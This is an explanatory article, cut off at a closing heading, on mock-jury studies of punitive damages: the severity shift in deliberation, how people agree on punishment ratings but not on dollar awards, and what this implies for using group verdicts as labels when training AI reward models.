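# Jury deliberation on punitive damages and the severity shift

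## Background: punitive damages, group verdicts and AI training

Punitive damages are money that a defendant in a civil lawsuit pays on top of compensation, as punishment and as a warning to others. Researchers in the United States have recruited people to serve on mock juries, which decide simulated cases. In these experiments, discussion usually produced a higher award than the median juror had privately favoured just before it. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) named this tendency the severity shift in *Deliberating about Dollars*. In one of their six-person juries, three members privately wrote down $10 million, and the others wrote down $2 million, $300,000 and $200,000. After talking, they agreed on $15 million, more than any of them had proposed alone.

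### The four decisions of a civil jury

A jury in a US civil case can face four questions, in order. It first decides liability, which is whether the defendant wrongfully harmed the plaintiff, the person who is suing. If it finds the defendant liable, it sets compensatory damages, the money that makes up for the plaintiff's loss. It then decides whether the defendant also deserves punishment and, if so, the dollar amount of punitive damages.

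The law separates compensation from punishment. In an ordinary negligence case, as Diamond and Salerno explain in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, compensation should depend on the injury, not on how careless the defendant was. The degree of carelessness matters when jurors consider punishment. Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.5 Punitive Damages*, a model instruction for federal trial judges in the western states, jurors may punish only conduct that was malicious, oppressive or in reckless disregard of the plaintiff's rights, and they may decline to punish even then. The plaintiff has to prove the case for punishment, and several states require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one of more likely than not. In suits against companies, California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent committed the misconduct, authorised it or knowingly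 approved it afterwards, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025).

Some courts split the decision on punitive damages into two stages. In a Florida instruction that Justia reproduces, the jury first decides whether the conduct warrants punishment, and the two sides may present more evidence and argument about the amount only after that decision. In June 2026, as Feraday reported in *The price of malice* (2026), a California jury added $22 million in punitive damages to what the family of two brothers who died in 2020 had already won. This brought the total to more than $198 million, about a ninth of it punitive. An appeals court may overturn punitive damages if the jury did not first find the defendant at fault. A Pennsylvania appeals court threw out $22 million in punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson in a talcum powder case because,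 as O'Brien reported in *Court* (2026), the same jury had concluded that the company was not to blame.

Juries rarely award punitive damages. Diamond and Salerno report that in state-court tort trials (suits over wrongful injury) in 2005, plaintiffs won 51 percent of the cases that went to a jury, and juries awarded punitive damages in 3 percent of those wins, or fewer than 2 percent of all verdicts. The median punitive award was $55,000, and 17 percent of punitive awards reached $1 million. A jury considering $10 million is therefore unusual, though the possibility of facing one may still affect how companies settle their cases.

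### An amount with no correct answer

When jurors reach the question of how much to award, a California judge tells them that there is "no fixed formula" and gives them three factors to consider. The first is how reprehensible the conduct was. Jurors may ask whether it caused physical harm, whether the company disregarded people's health or safety, whether it knowingly took advantage of a financially weak plaintiff, and whether it used trickery or acted this way as a regular practice. The second is whether the amount bears a reasonable relationship to the plaintiff's harm. The third is what amount, given the company's finances, would punish it and discourage a repeat.

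Jurors can answer all of these questions and still not know how much to award on a scale that starts at zero and has no upper limit. Most people would agree that a company deserves a heavy penalty if it lied for years about a dangerous product, but nothing in the list settles whether "heavy" means $500,000 or $50 million.

In *What's It Worth?*, Hans describes a model she developed with the psychologist Valerie Reyna of how jurors set damages. A juror first makes sense of the evidence as a story, then uses it to make two yes-or-no judgments, on liability and on whether damages are warranted. Next, the juror roughly ranks the deserved damages as low, medium or high, and finally constructs a number on the spot. Jurors who know the going rate for such an injury will draw on it. Others use figures they heard during the case, or numbers that seem large or small in everyday life. Hans considers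 this final step orderly enough to explain, unlike commentators who call it erratic. But on her account, two jurors who agree that an award should be high could still write down very different sums.

Legislatures and judges set upper limits on punitive damages, and judges apply them after the verdict. According to the Ninth Circuit's commentary, the jury chooses the amount, but the constitutional ceiling on it is a question of law for the court. The Supreme Court has declined to fix a rigid maximum ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but some states have their own caps. Relatives of a child killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting sued the broadcaster Alex Jones for defamation, and in August 2026 a Texas appeals court applied the state's caps to cut the punitive damages from $45.2 million to $1.5 million (Laguerre, *Appeals Court Slashes Alex Jones Sandy Hook Judgment to $1.5M*, 2026).

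The lack of a formula reflects the fact that jurors are answering a normative question rather than a factual one. Evidence can in principle settle a factual question, such as whether a company knew that its product was dangerous. A normative question concerns what ought to happen, and people who agree on every fact can still answer it differently. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Cooper v. Leatherman* (2001), a case about how closely appeals courts should review punitive awards. In FindLaw's text of the opinion, the Court calls a jury's assessment of compensation "essentially a factual determination" and its imposition of punitive damages "an expression of its moral condemnation".

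Setting compensation can also involve value judgments. Pain has no market price, and the federal pattern instruction on compensation that Hans quotes requires only that the sum be "neither inadequate nor excessive". She argues that even an award for whiplash after a car crash reflects the community's values. She was responding to the legal scholar Jason Solomon, who had argued that juries rarely apply such values because punitive damages are rare and pain and suffering is the only other open-ended category. Both treat punitive damages as a normative judgment.

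Researchers cannot measure the correct punishment for a company, so they cannot check whether deliberation brought a jury closer to it, as they could if a group were estimating the height of a building. They can instead compare a group's verdict with its members' earlier views, or with another group's verdict on the same facts.

### Comparing a group with its members

Researchers can rarely make such comparisons with real juries. Diamond and Salerno recount that an early attempt to tape-record several juries caused an uproar after someone played a tape at a judicial conference. Legislators then banned the recording of deliberations in federal courts and most state courts. A later project in Arizona obtained permission to film 50 civil juries. Courts also do not ask jurors to write down a figure before deliberating.

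Mock juries avoid these obstacles but are less realistic. Diamond and Salerno note that more and less realistic simulations tend to produce similar verdicts, but nobody knows how closely any simulation matches a real jury. Bare case summaries can mislead if they leave out things that would have swayed jurors at a trial.

In a mock jury, researchers can record each member's predeliberation judgment, which is what the juror privately thinks right before the group talks. The median is the middle judgment when they are ranked or, in a group of even size, the point halfway between the middle two. For the jury that awarded $15 million, the middle two were $2 million and $10 million, so the median was $6 million. One extreme member barely affects the median. If one of the jurors who wrote $10 million had written $1 billion instead, the mean would have jumped from about $5.4 million to about $170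 million, but the median would still have been $6 million.

A statistical jury is a group whose members never talk to each other, and its "verdict" is the median of their private judgments. It is a baseline for measuring the effect of deliberation. Those six people would have awarded $6 million as a statistical jury, but they awarded two and a half times that after deliberating.

This kind of gap between a group's decision and the typical prior view of its members is called a choice shift. Group polarization is a change in the members' private views, which become more extreme after discussion in the direction they already leaned.

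Suppose five people privately rate how severely to punish a company, from 0 to 10, and write 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. Their median is 7, on the severe side of the scale's midpoint. They discuss the case and return a joint rating of 9, which is a choice shift of two points. A researcher then asks each of them again in private. If they give the same ratings as before, they went along with the joint rating without changing their minds, and the group has not polarized. If they write 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9, their own views have moved further in the direction they already leaned, and the group has polarized. This could have happened even if nobody had asked them for a joint rating.

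Psychologists discovered these effects while studying risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students a set of dilemmas about imaginary people. In one, an engineer had to choose between a secure job and a better-paid one at a new firm that might fail. Each student stated the lowest chance of success at which he would recommend the gamble, and then groups discussed the dilemmas until they agreed. On average, the groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone, even though committees had a reputation for caution. Researchers called this change the risky shift.

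The name "risky shift" proved too narrow, because groups moved towards caution on some dilemmas, including one about whether a couple should marry despite sharp disagreements. Groups generally moved further in the direction their members already leaned, whether towards risk or caution. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in opinions that had nothing to do with risk. After group discussion, French students who already viewed President de Gaulle favourably thought even more highly of him, and their unfavourable view of Americans became more negative.

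If juries followed this pattern, discussion would raise punishments in grave cases and lower them in mild ones. Sunstein and colleagues found this when jurors rated punishment on a bounded scale, but dollar awards generally shifted upward. They attributed the upward shift to an advantage in argument for jurors who favor higher awards.

### Group verdicts as labels for AI

An AI model learns from a training signal, which consists of labels, ratings or rewards that mark some outputs as better than others. For a computer program or a mathematical proof, an automatic check can supply the signal. No such check exists for advice on a moral dilemma, so developers rely on human judgment. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could read,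 and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. A consistent bias in people's judgments can pass into the reward model and then into the first model's behaviour. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as another way to obtain a signal. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge's verdict on who argued better serves as the reward. The hope is that a judge can recognise the better case even on a question too hard for the judge to answer unaided.

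A single judge brings only one person's values to a contested question of value. A group seems better because its members have different outlooks, must give reasons to people who disagree, and end with one answer that a training process can use. Courts already use juries this way, and Hans describes an award as combining the evaluations of six or twelve diverse members of the community. But a developer can get one answer from six people either by taking the median of their private judgments, as with a statistical jury, or by letting them talk and recording what they agree on. For the six people in the opening example, the median gives a label of $6 million and deliberation gives a label of $15 million.

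No one can check either figure against a correct one. Deliberation may correct mistakes and biases that the members brought with them, making the group's verdict a better guide to their considered values. Or the discussion may itself shift the verdict, and a model trained on the verdict would learn that shift as if it were part of those values. Which of these happens may depend on whether the group has to agree on a rating or on a sum of money.

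## Single-juror experiments: agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

Two years before publishing their work on deliberation, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein studied how far jurors agree when they don't discuss the case. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998) reported substantial agreement on how outrageous a defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be. Dollar awards were much more erratic, so one jury's award poorly predicted another's on the same facts. A longer account of the study appears in their working paper, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). Exxon provided funding for the research.

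### Ten cases and three scales

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, and paid each $35. At a downtown hotel, participants read instructions about a civil juror's job and then judged ten short personal injury cases. Most finished within 45 minutes. In every case, an injured person had sued a company and a jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation, so participants had to decide only on punishment.

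The cases ranged from flagrant misconduct to near innocence. In one, six-year-old Joan Glover swallowed a large number of allergy pills from a bottle with a poorly designed childproof cap. The cap failed far more often than any other in the industry, and an internal company document called the federal rule on such caps "stupid" and "unnecessary". In another, 75-year-old Sarah Stanley hurt her back while following an exercise video that suited people in good shape. The producer had assumed viewers would know their own limits.

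The researchers wrote each of the ten cases with the company earning either $10–20 million or $100–200 million a year. For four of the cases, they also wrote a milder and a more serious account of the injury, which made 28 versions in all. Each participant saw one version of each case.

Three groups of participants each used a different scale. The first group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 6 ("absolutely outrageous"). The second rated how much punishment the company deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 ("extremely severe"). The third wrote down a sum in dollars. Because each participant used only one scale, no one could fit a dollar figure to a rating they had already given.

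The researchers first compared the average answers of different demographic groups across the 28 versions. They used correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. On punishment, the correlation was 0.974 between men's and women's averages, 0.975 between Black and white participants' averages, and at least 0.986 between income groups and between age groups. Women were slightly harsher than men, by 0.37 points on the punishment scale, but ranked the cases in almost the same order.

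These figures are averages over many people, so they understate individual disagreement. Sunstein and colleagues noted that people within each group still differed considerably. They also warned that the agreement might not extend to other areas of law, such as civil rights, where Black participants might rate the cases more severely than white participants.

### Statistical juries of twelve

A jury is far smaller than a demographic group, so the researchers also tested how well twelve people's judgments would predict another twelve's. For each version of each case, a computer drew twelve answers at random from the people who had judged it on a given scale, and took the median as the verdict of a "statistical jury." Doing this for all 28 versions gave one set of verdicts. The researchers produced 60 sets for each scale and calculated the correlation between every pair.

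For twelve-member juries, the typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other can account for, which was about 79 percent for punishment and 18 percent for dollars. With 30 members, the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80, still lower than the twelve-member correlations for outrage and punishment.

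The table gives results for six of the 28 versions, all with the larger company. Where a case had two accounts of the injury, the table uses the more serious one.

| Case | Average punishment rating (0–6) | Median award | Range covering 95 percent of simulated juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child swallows allergy pills | 5.14 | $2,000,000 | $500,000 to $15,000,000 |
| Drunk security guard shoots a circus visitor | 4.95 | $560,000 | $200,000 to $2,750,000 |
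| Airbag opens without warning | 3.27 | $300,000 | $100,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Baldness treatment scars a user | 2.64 | $200,000 | $50,000 to $750,000 |
| Child's pajamas catch fire | 1.24 | $0 | $0 to $350,000 |
| Exercise video injures an older woman | 0.51 | $0 | $0 to $1,000 |

In the allergy case, the top of the range is thirty times the bottom, although every simulated jury came from the same pool of people and judged the same facts.

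The choice of cases partly explains the high correlations for ratings. Half of the 28 versions had average punishment ratings between 4.1 and 5.2, and another six were below 1.3. Any jury that saw the drug company's conduct as much worse than the exercise video maker's would therefore rank the cases in roughly the same order. Using only moderately bad cases would have been a harder test of agreement.

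The correlation for dollars is low partly because a few enormous awards weigh heavily in any calculation that uses plain dollars. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling counts the same, so a jump from $10 million to $20 million matters no more than one from $100,000 to $200,000. Sunstein and colleagues accepted that awards are fairly predictable on such a scale, but replied that companies have to pay in dollars, and that the same conduct could cost a company either a modest sum or a disastrous one.

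### From conduct to a number

The researchers explained the results with the outrage model, which breaks a juror's decision into steps. The juror judges the company's conduct by social norms and feels some degree of outrage. That outrage and the harm to the victim together produce a wish to punish, or punitive intent, which the juror then has to express in dollars. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argued that such dollar figures express attitudes more than they reveal economic preferences.

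The researchers tested these steps by comparing different versions of the cases. If outrage depends on conduct alone, a worse injury should leave it unchanged but increase the wish to punish. As predicted, participants rated the company's behaviour as equally outrageous whether the injury was mild or serious, but gave slightly higher punishment ratings when it was serious. The average award rose from $727,599 to $1,171,251. Compensation was $200,000 in both versions, so only the description of the injury could have caused the increase.

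Company size had no significant effect on ratings of outrage or punishment, but the average award was $526,398 against medium-sized companies and $1,009,994 against large ones. The researchers' explanation is that a larger company must pay more to be punished as severely. However, the large companies' profits were ten times as high, while the awards against them were less than twice as high.

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues later condensed the model into a formula in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), in which the award equals the outrageousness of the conduct times the severity of the harm times a "translation factor" that converts the result into dollars. They reported that the formula, using harm ratings from a small group of Princeton students, predicted the awards in the 28 versions quite accurately.

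Suppose two jurors both score the conduct at 4 and the harm at 3, for a product of 12. If one juror's translation factor is $50,000 and the other's is $1 million, their awards are $600,000 and $12 million, even though they scored the conduct and harm identically.

The researchers found a precedent for this in laboratory studies of the senses. When psychologists ask people to rate the loudness of sounds on a scale with no upper limit, they usually begin with a modulus, a reference case with an assigned number. They might play a sound, assign it a 5, and ask people to rate other sounds in comparison. Without a modulus, people make up their own. One listener may call the first sound 200 and the second 500, while another calls them 10 and 25. Both judged the second sound two and a half times as loud as the first, but their numbers differ by a factor of twenty.

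Punitive damages have the same structure, since the dollar scale has no upper limit and jurors get no reference case. In the laboratory, ratings on such scales typically vary widely from person to person, include a few very high values, and spread out more as the typical rating rises. The simulated awards show the same features. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) still gives this explanation and attributes much of the variation in awards to the arbitrary reference points that individual jurors and judges choose.

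### Judging a case alone or beside others

Participants in the 899-person study judged their first case before seeing any others, as a real juror would. They tended to rate cases judged alone closer to the middle of the scale. When they could compare several cases, they rated serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. This effect was small compared with the disagreement over dollars, but the study used only personal injury cases, ten in all.

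Sunstein and colleagues then tested how people compare different kinds of harm, using 1,035 jury-eligible people from the same county. Participants judged one case alone and then received a second from another category. In one pair, one case involved a child whom a faulty safety cap had failed to protect, and the other involved a leasing agency that had bought repainted cars sold as new. Participants said whether the second company deserved more punishment than the first, less, or the same amount, and then judged it on the same scale as before. Some saw the injury case first and others second, so the researchers could compare judgments of that case with and without a financial case for comparison.

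The median award in the three injury cases averaged $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they had just considered a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

The researchers attribute the change to people judging a case against others of its kind. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare the eagle with birds and the cabin with buildings. Likewise, a juror who sees only a fraud case compares it with other frauds, and can impose a heavy penalty if it is a bad one. When the juror also sees a case about an injured child, the same fraud clearly seems less serious. The design may have exaggerated the change, since participants had to compare the two companies explicitly before giving the second award.

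Punishment ratings moved in the same way, even though that scale ran only from 0 to 8, so a bounded scale does not fix the standard of comparison. In the earlier study, people agreed about punishment when every case came from one broad category. Sunstein and colleagues expected less agreement about how to rank a personal injury against, for example, environmental damage.

### Requested sums and reference awards

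A juror with no modulus may use whatever number is available. Psychologists call this anchoring. People's estimates move towards a figure they have seen, even when they consider it irrelevant. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne tested this for punitive damages in a 1999 study. Sunstein and colleagues report that mock jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more, and also when the plaintiff came from their own community. In the outrage model, the request directly affects the dollar figure, whereas a local victim probably strengthens the wish to punish.

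A request can also be too high. The psychologists Mollie Marti and Roselle Wissler told mock jurors that a plaintiff wanted $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, the $15 million request produced higher average awards than the $1.5 million one, but jurors saw the $25 million request as overreaching and reacted against it.

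The wording of a request for damages can affect awards even when the total is the same. In *All anchors are not created equal*, 180 people read about an injury for which the plaintiff wanted about $175,000 over two years. Some saw the total, some saw the equivalent of $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month, and some saw no request. The total and the hourly rate led to larger awards than the monthly rate or no request. Awards also varied more among people who saw the hourly rate than among those who saw the monthly rate. The experiment concerned compensation for pain and suffering, not punitive damages.

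The defence can answer with a much lower figure, but many defence lawyers are reluctant to, because jurors may take it as an admission of liability. That risk should be smaller in a two-stage trial, once the jury has decided to punish the company. Vidmar (2004) points out in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* that a defence figure gives real jurors something to compare with the plaintiff's demand.

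Real jurors may also resist a demand more than people in experiments do. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011) studied the deliberations of juries that awarded damages in 31 cases. Jurors often called the sums plaintiffs requested for pain and suffering outrageous, and those requests influenced them less than requests based on more objective evidence. An anchor can influence even people who reject it, so the jurors' complaints alone do not show that they resisted the requests, but Diamond and colleagues found the same scepticism in the verdicts. They concluded that extreme requests may not have much undue influence.

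Reference awards can make jurors' figures more consistent. Michael Saks and colleagues tested this for pain and suffering awards in 1997. They gave some mock jurors the average award for similar injuries, others the range that covered 80 percent of such awards, and a third group both. Another group read about four similar cases and the award in each. Sunstein and colleagues report that awards varied dramatically less with each kind of guidance, and argue that each worked by supplying a modulus.

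A reference figure has to be informative to have this effect. Jurors told that a trivially reckless act deserves $200 would still not know how much to award in a case about a drug company. Whoever selects the reference cases also influences the size of awards, since jurors who read about four low awards are likely to settle on a lower figure than those who read about four high ones.

Hans and Reyna propose a model in which jurors judge the deserved damages to be low, medium or high before choosing a number. With Rebecca Helm, they later tested numerical guidance by asking 154 people to set an award for pain and suffering and giving some of them a small or a large number. The number moved awards in the expected direction when its context made clear whether it was small or large. When the number had no meaningful connection to the decision, its size made no significant difference. Awards still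 varied widely, especially among people who thought the plaintiff deserved a medium amount.

### Converting ratings into dollars

Because people agreed more on ratings than on dollars, Sunstein and colleagues proposed that juries supply only a rating. A court would then convert the rating into an award, using a formula based on a large survey. In the survey, some people would rate the punishment in a range of cases and others would set dollar amounts.

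The researchers tried this with their own data, defining the community's view of a case as the median award of everyone who had judged it in dollars. They then fitted separate curves for medium and large companies, each of the form *award = a × rating^b*, where *b* determines how steeply awards rise with the rating and *a* sets their overall level.

Next, they simulated 100 juries that set dollars directly and 100 that gave ratings, which were then converted to dollars. They measured the typical error as the root-mean-square gap between the juries' awards and the community's median. The converted ratings had a smaller error in 25 of the 28 versions. In the median case, juries that set dollars directly had 2.18 times the error of those that gave ratings. For the allergy pills case with a medium-sized company, using converted ratings reduced the typical error from $913,481 to $402,414.

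This test somewhat favoured the proposal, because the researchers measured the errors on the same 28 versions they had used to fit the curves. A court would have to apply the formula to new cases, which might not fit the curves as well.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to choose the formula, and the jury's rating cannot show which one is right. If *b* is 2 and *a* is $40,000, a rating of 5 becomes $1 million. If *a* is $400,000, the same rating becomes $10 million. Either formula would make awards equally consistent from one jury to the next in relative terms, because multiplying every award by ten does not change their proportions.

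A survey could settle the choice by taking the public's median awards as the standard. But the respondents would also be choosing dollar figures without a modulus. A large sample would make the median stable without giving respondents a better idea of what a $1 million penalty would do to a company. Sunstein and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that experts could set the conversion instead, based on the likely effects of different awards. The jury would decide how severe the punishment should be, in words or points, and the experts would convert that rating into dollars.

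The proposal also raises practical problems. Officials would have to decide which cases belong together, and the researchers suggested perhaps repeating the survey every five years as social norms change. Jurors who learned the formula could raise or lower their rating to reach the award they wanted. Jurors might also doubt that a number from 0 to 6 means anything.

For these reasons the researchers preferred a version based on rankings. A jury might receive ten reference cases and decide whether the defendant's conduct was worse than each. If it was worse than seven, the case would score 8 out of 11, and a formula would convert the score into dollars. People found it easier to agree on an order than on exact ratings, but this method gives power to whoever writes the reference cases. A set full of extreme misconduct would make most defendants look mild and lower the awards against them. The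 researchers offered all these schemes partly as thought experiments.

### Short scenarios and bounded scales

Vidmar objected that the 899-person study gave jurors too little information. The median scenario was eight sentences long. Real jurors may hear days or weeks of testimony, watch witnesses being cross-examined, and listen to experts argue about what the company can afford. They also decide whether the company is liable and discuss the case before setting an award. The study included none of this. Vidmar also wrote as if each participant had used all three scales, although the study gave each scale to a separate group.

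The researchers had acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that arguments from both sides might increase or reduce the differences between jurors, and that lawyers might use jury selection to exclude people with unusual ideas about money. They were also starting the study of deliberating groups that became *Deliberating about Dollars*.

Short scenarios alone cannot explain why ratings were so much more predictable than dollars, because both groups read the same eight or so sentences. But a full trial could help jurors more with dollars than with ratings. The participants knew the compensation and the rough size of the company's profits, but they had no requested sum, no defence figure and no expert testimony about what a given penalty would mean for the company. Any of these might give the jurors in a case a shared reference point, which would probably bring their awards closer together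 than in the study, though the reference point could itself be arbitrary.

Vidmar also questioned whether it makes sense to compare a bounded scale with an open-ended one. On a scale from 0 to 6, two people can never be more than six points apart, however strongly they disagree. One juror may want to fine a company $1 million and another may want to bankrupt it, but both can circle 6, so part of the apparent agreement comes from the scale. Labels such as "severe" add to the problem because, as Sunstein and colleagues conceded, people may interpret them differently.

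Jurors who agree on ratings may therefore want the same degree of punishment and differ only in how they express it in money, as in the outrage model, or they may want different degrees of punishment, which the rating scale compresses and the dollar scale reveals. One result favours the outrage model. Across the 28 versions, the punishment ratings of twelve people correlated at 0.77 with the whole sample's median awards, whereas the dollar awards of twelve people correlated at only 0.69. Ratings were thus a good guide to which cases would attract large awards. But this result concerns differences between cases, and it leaves open whether two jurors who both circle 5 for the same company want it punished equally.

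## The experiment with 509 deliberating juries

The 899 people in the Texas study never discussed their cases, so their medians would be a good guide to what juries do only if a group that deliberates ends up near its median member. To test this, the same three researchers asked 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, to deliberate on 509 mock juries. *Deliberating about Dollars*, by Sunstein and colleagues, reports the results. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman's 1999 draft of that article, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, gives more detail about individual jurors and interprets some of the results differently. Exxon again supported the research.

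### Six people, half an hour, two verdicts

A survey firm recruited and paid the participants, all eligible for jury service, and the researchers assigned them to juries at random. Each jury had six members, except six juries that had five because too few people turned up. Each jury considered one of fifteen personal injury cases. Ten were fuller versions of the Texas cases, and five were new. Participants watched a video of a professional actor reading the case and the instructions, and also read the text themselves. In every case the company made $100–200 million a year in profit and had to pay $200,000 in compensation, so neither figure could explain differences in punishment.

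The main addition to the Texas cases was a paragraph of closing argument for each side. In the allergy pills case, the family's lawyer called the company's disregard for children's safety abhorrent and said that such greed deserved a high award. The company's lawyer replied that the cap worked in most cases. She also argued that the company might not have broken the federal rule, since an official had only warned it verbally and had required no action. Neither lawyer named a sum. The evidence was still much briefer than in a trial, an objection Vidmar raised to all of these experiments.

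Each jury had to reach two verdicts, one in dollars and one as a punishment rating from 0 (none) through 4 (substantial) to 8 (extremely severe). Some juries started with dollars and others with ratings. Jurors first recorded private judgments on one scale, then had thirty minutes to agree unanimously on a verdict. Next, they recorded private judgments on the other scale and deliberated again to reach the second verdict.

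Members had already discussed the case once by the time they recorded their second private judgment. For juries that began with ratings, the "predeliberation" dollar figures therefore came after a discussion of how severely to punish the company. Schkade and colleagues found no significant differences between the two orders and combined the results. They also concluded from this that agreeing on a rating first does little to make a jury's dollar award more predictable.

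Within the time limit, 91 percent of juries reached a unanimous rating, but only 82 percent reached a unanimous dollar award. Schkade and colleagues analysed the 401 juries that reached both. The other 108 may have included many of the most divided groups, so the results describe juries that could settle their differences fairly quickly. The researchers report that including every available verdict produced the same pattern, with slightly different numbers.

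The Phoenix participants ranked the cases much as the Texans had. For the ten cases that both studies used, the two samples' rankings correlated at 0.90 for punishment ratings and 0.98 for dollar awards. Demographic groups within the Phoenix sample also agreed closely. Average ratings correlated at 0.99 between men and women and at 0.92 between white and Hispanic participants.

### Whether to punish, and how severely

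The juries usually awarded money if most of their members had privately wanted to, and usually awarded nothing if most had written zero. Of the 401 juries, 330 awarded some money.

In three of the fifteen cases, both the median juror and the median jury awarded nothing. These were the exercise video, the burning pajamas, and a new case about a shopper who fell when an escalator suddenly stopped. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that reprints the study, Feigenson (2003) suggested that such results might temper the book's picture of juries as too ready to punish.

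The table shows results for eight of the cases. The figures for jurors are their private judgments, and the figures for juries are the verdicts they reached after deliberating.

| Case | Jurors' average rating (0–8) | Juries' average rating (0–8) | Median juror's award | Median jury's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molten sulphur container fails and injures a seaman | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
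| Drunk security guard shoots a circus visitor | 5.37 | 5.75 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Child swallows allergy pills | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Defective yacht sinks and a man nearly drowns | 4.86 | 5.22 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Airbag opens without warning | 3.77 | 4.07 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Baldness treatment scars a user | 2.71 | 2.48 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Computer monitor's radiation makes a secretary ill | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
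| Escalator stops and a shopper falls | 1.36 | 1.13 | $0 | $0 |

Deliberation pushed ratings away from the middle of the scale. The average rating rose in all ten of the more serious cases and fell in all five of the milder ones. The largest change was less than one point, from 4.54 to 5.42, in a case about a faulty wheelchair lift. Sunstein puts the dividing line at the midpoint, 4. Juries tended to return a higher rating than their median member had chosen if that member chose 4 or more, and a lower one if that member chose less than 4.

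Schkade and colleagues describe this as group polarization, but the study measured only a choice shift, because jurors did not give private judgments on the same scale again after deliberating. Sunstein therefore goes further than the data when he writes that discussion makes outraged people more outraged.

### Awards above the median member

Deliberation raised dollar awards sharply in serious cases and did not lower the median award in any of the fifteen cases. In the five cases with the highest awards, the typical jury awarded about five times as much as the typical juror had wanted before deliberating. In the next five it awarded about twice as much, and in the bottom five the two amounts were nearly equal.

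The baseline makes some difference to these comparisons. In the molten sulphur case, the median was $1.5 million for single jurors and $1.875 million for statistical juries. The median deliberating jury awarded $10 million, more than five times the statistical jury figure.

In the 1999 draft, the researchers still described the dollar results as ordinary polarization, in which large awards grow and small ones shrink. They suggested that awards in the mildest cases had not fallen only because they were already at or near zero. As further evidence, they noted that whenever a jury's members gave an average rating below 1, its award was no higher than the lowest figure any member had written. But in such a mild case, at least one member would often have written zero, so a jury that awarded nothing would match its lowest member even if most of the others had also written zero and discussion had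 changed nothing.

By the time they published the article, the researchers had concluded that dollar awards shifted upward in general. Their main evidence is that 83 percent of the 330 non-zero awards were higher than the jury's median member had wanted. Leaving out the zero awards favours this result somewhat, because it excludes any jury whose members were persuaded during discussion not to punish the company. But even if all 71 juries that awarded nothing are counted against the shift, about 68 percent of the 401 juries still awarded more than their median member had wanted.

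Some juries awarded more than any member had privately favored. Sunstein gives the example of a jury whose private figures were $200,000, $500,000, $2 million, $5 million and $10 million. It awarded $50 million, which was 25 times the median and five times the highest figure.

How often this happened is less clear than later accounts suggest. Sunstein writes that the award was at least as high as the highest private figure in 27 percent of cases. In their working paper, Sunstein and colleagues give that percentage once for all non-zero awards, but elsewhere break it down only for the ten most severe cases. The 1999 draft gives 21 percent in the main text and 20 percent in a footnote. These numbers would be roughly consistent if the draft counted all juries and the later paper counted only those that awarded money, since 21 percent of 401 is about 84 juries and 27 percent of 330 is about 89.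 If so, roughly one jury in five awarded at least as much as its highest private figure.

The count includes juries that "reached" their highest member's figure without exceeding it. In one of Sunstein's examples, the private figures were $2 million, $2 million, $2.5 million, $50 million and $100 million, and the jury awarded $100 million. One juror persuading the others could explain that verdict, but not the $50 million verdict.

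Sunstein reports that juries whose members began with similar judgments shifted as much, on both scales, as juries whose members began far apart. Severity shifts were therefore not limited to juries in which one person began with an enormous figure.

### Measuring the shift by rank

Averaging the shifts in dollars would give enormous awards too much weight, and dollars are not directly comparable with points on a scale from 0 to 8. The researchers so introduced the deliberation shift measure (DSM), which depends only on where the verdict ranks among the jurors' private judgments.

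Suppose six jurors privately write $0, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $5 million, and the jury awards $750,000. The median is $400,000, halfway between the third and fourth figures, so three jurors wrote figures above it. The award exceeds one of those three figures, $500,000, so it has moved one third of the largest possible distance, and the DSM is 33 percent.

When no member's figure equals the verdict, the same result comes from a simple formula:

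*DSM = (members below the verdict − members above it) ÷ number of members × 100*

Here four members' private figures are below $750,000 and two are above it, so the DSM is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 33 percent. The DSM would be 100 percent for an award higher than all the private figures, −100 percent for one lower than all of them, and zero for one between the third and fourth figures.

One extreme juror cannot distort the DSM. If the juror who wrote $5 million had written $500 million, the DSM would still be 33 percent. The measure also works the same way for ratings and dollars, so the researchers could compare how discussion affected each.

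The DSM measures how consistently juries moved upward, but its weakness is that it ignores the size of the shift. The jury in the opening example awarded $15 million, although none of its members had individually written more than $10 million. Its DSM is 100 percent, and would have been the same if it had awarded $11 million or $1 billion. The medians in the table show how much money was involved.

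### How well one jury predicts another

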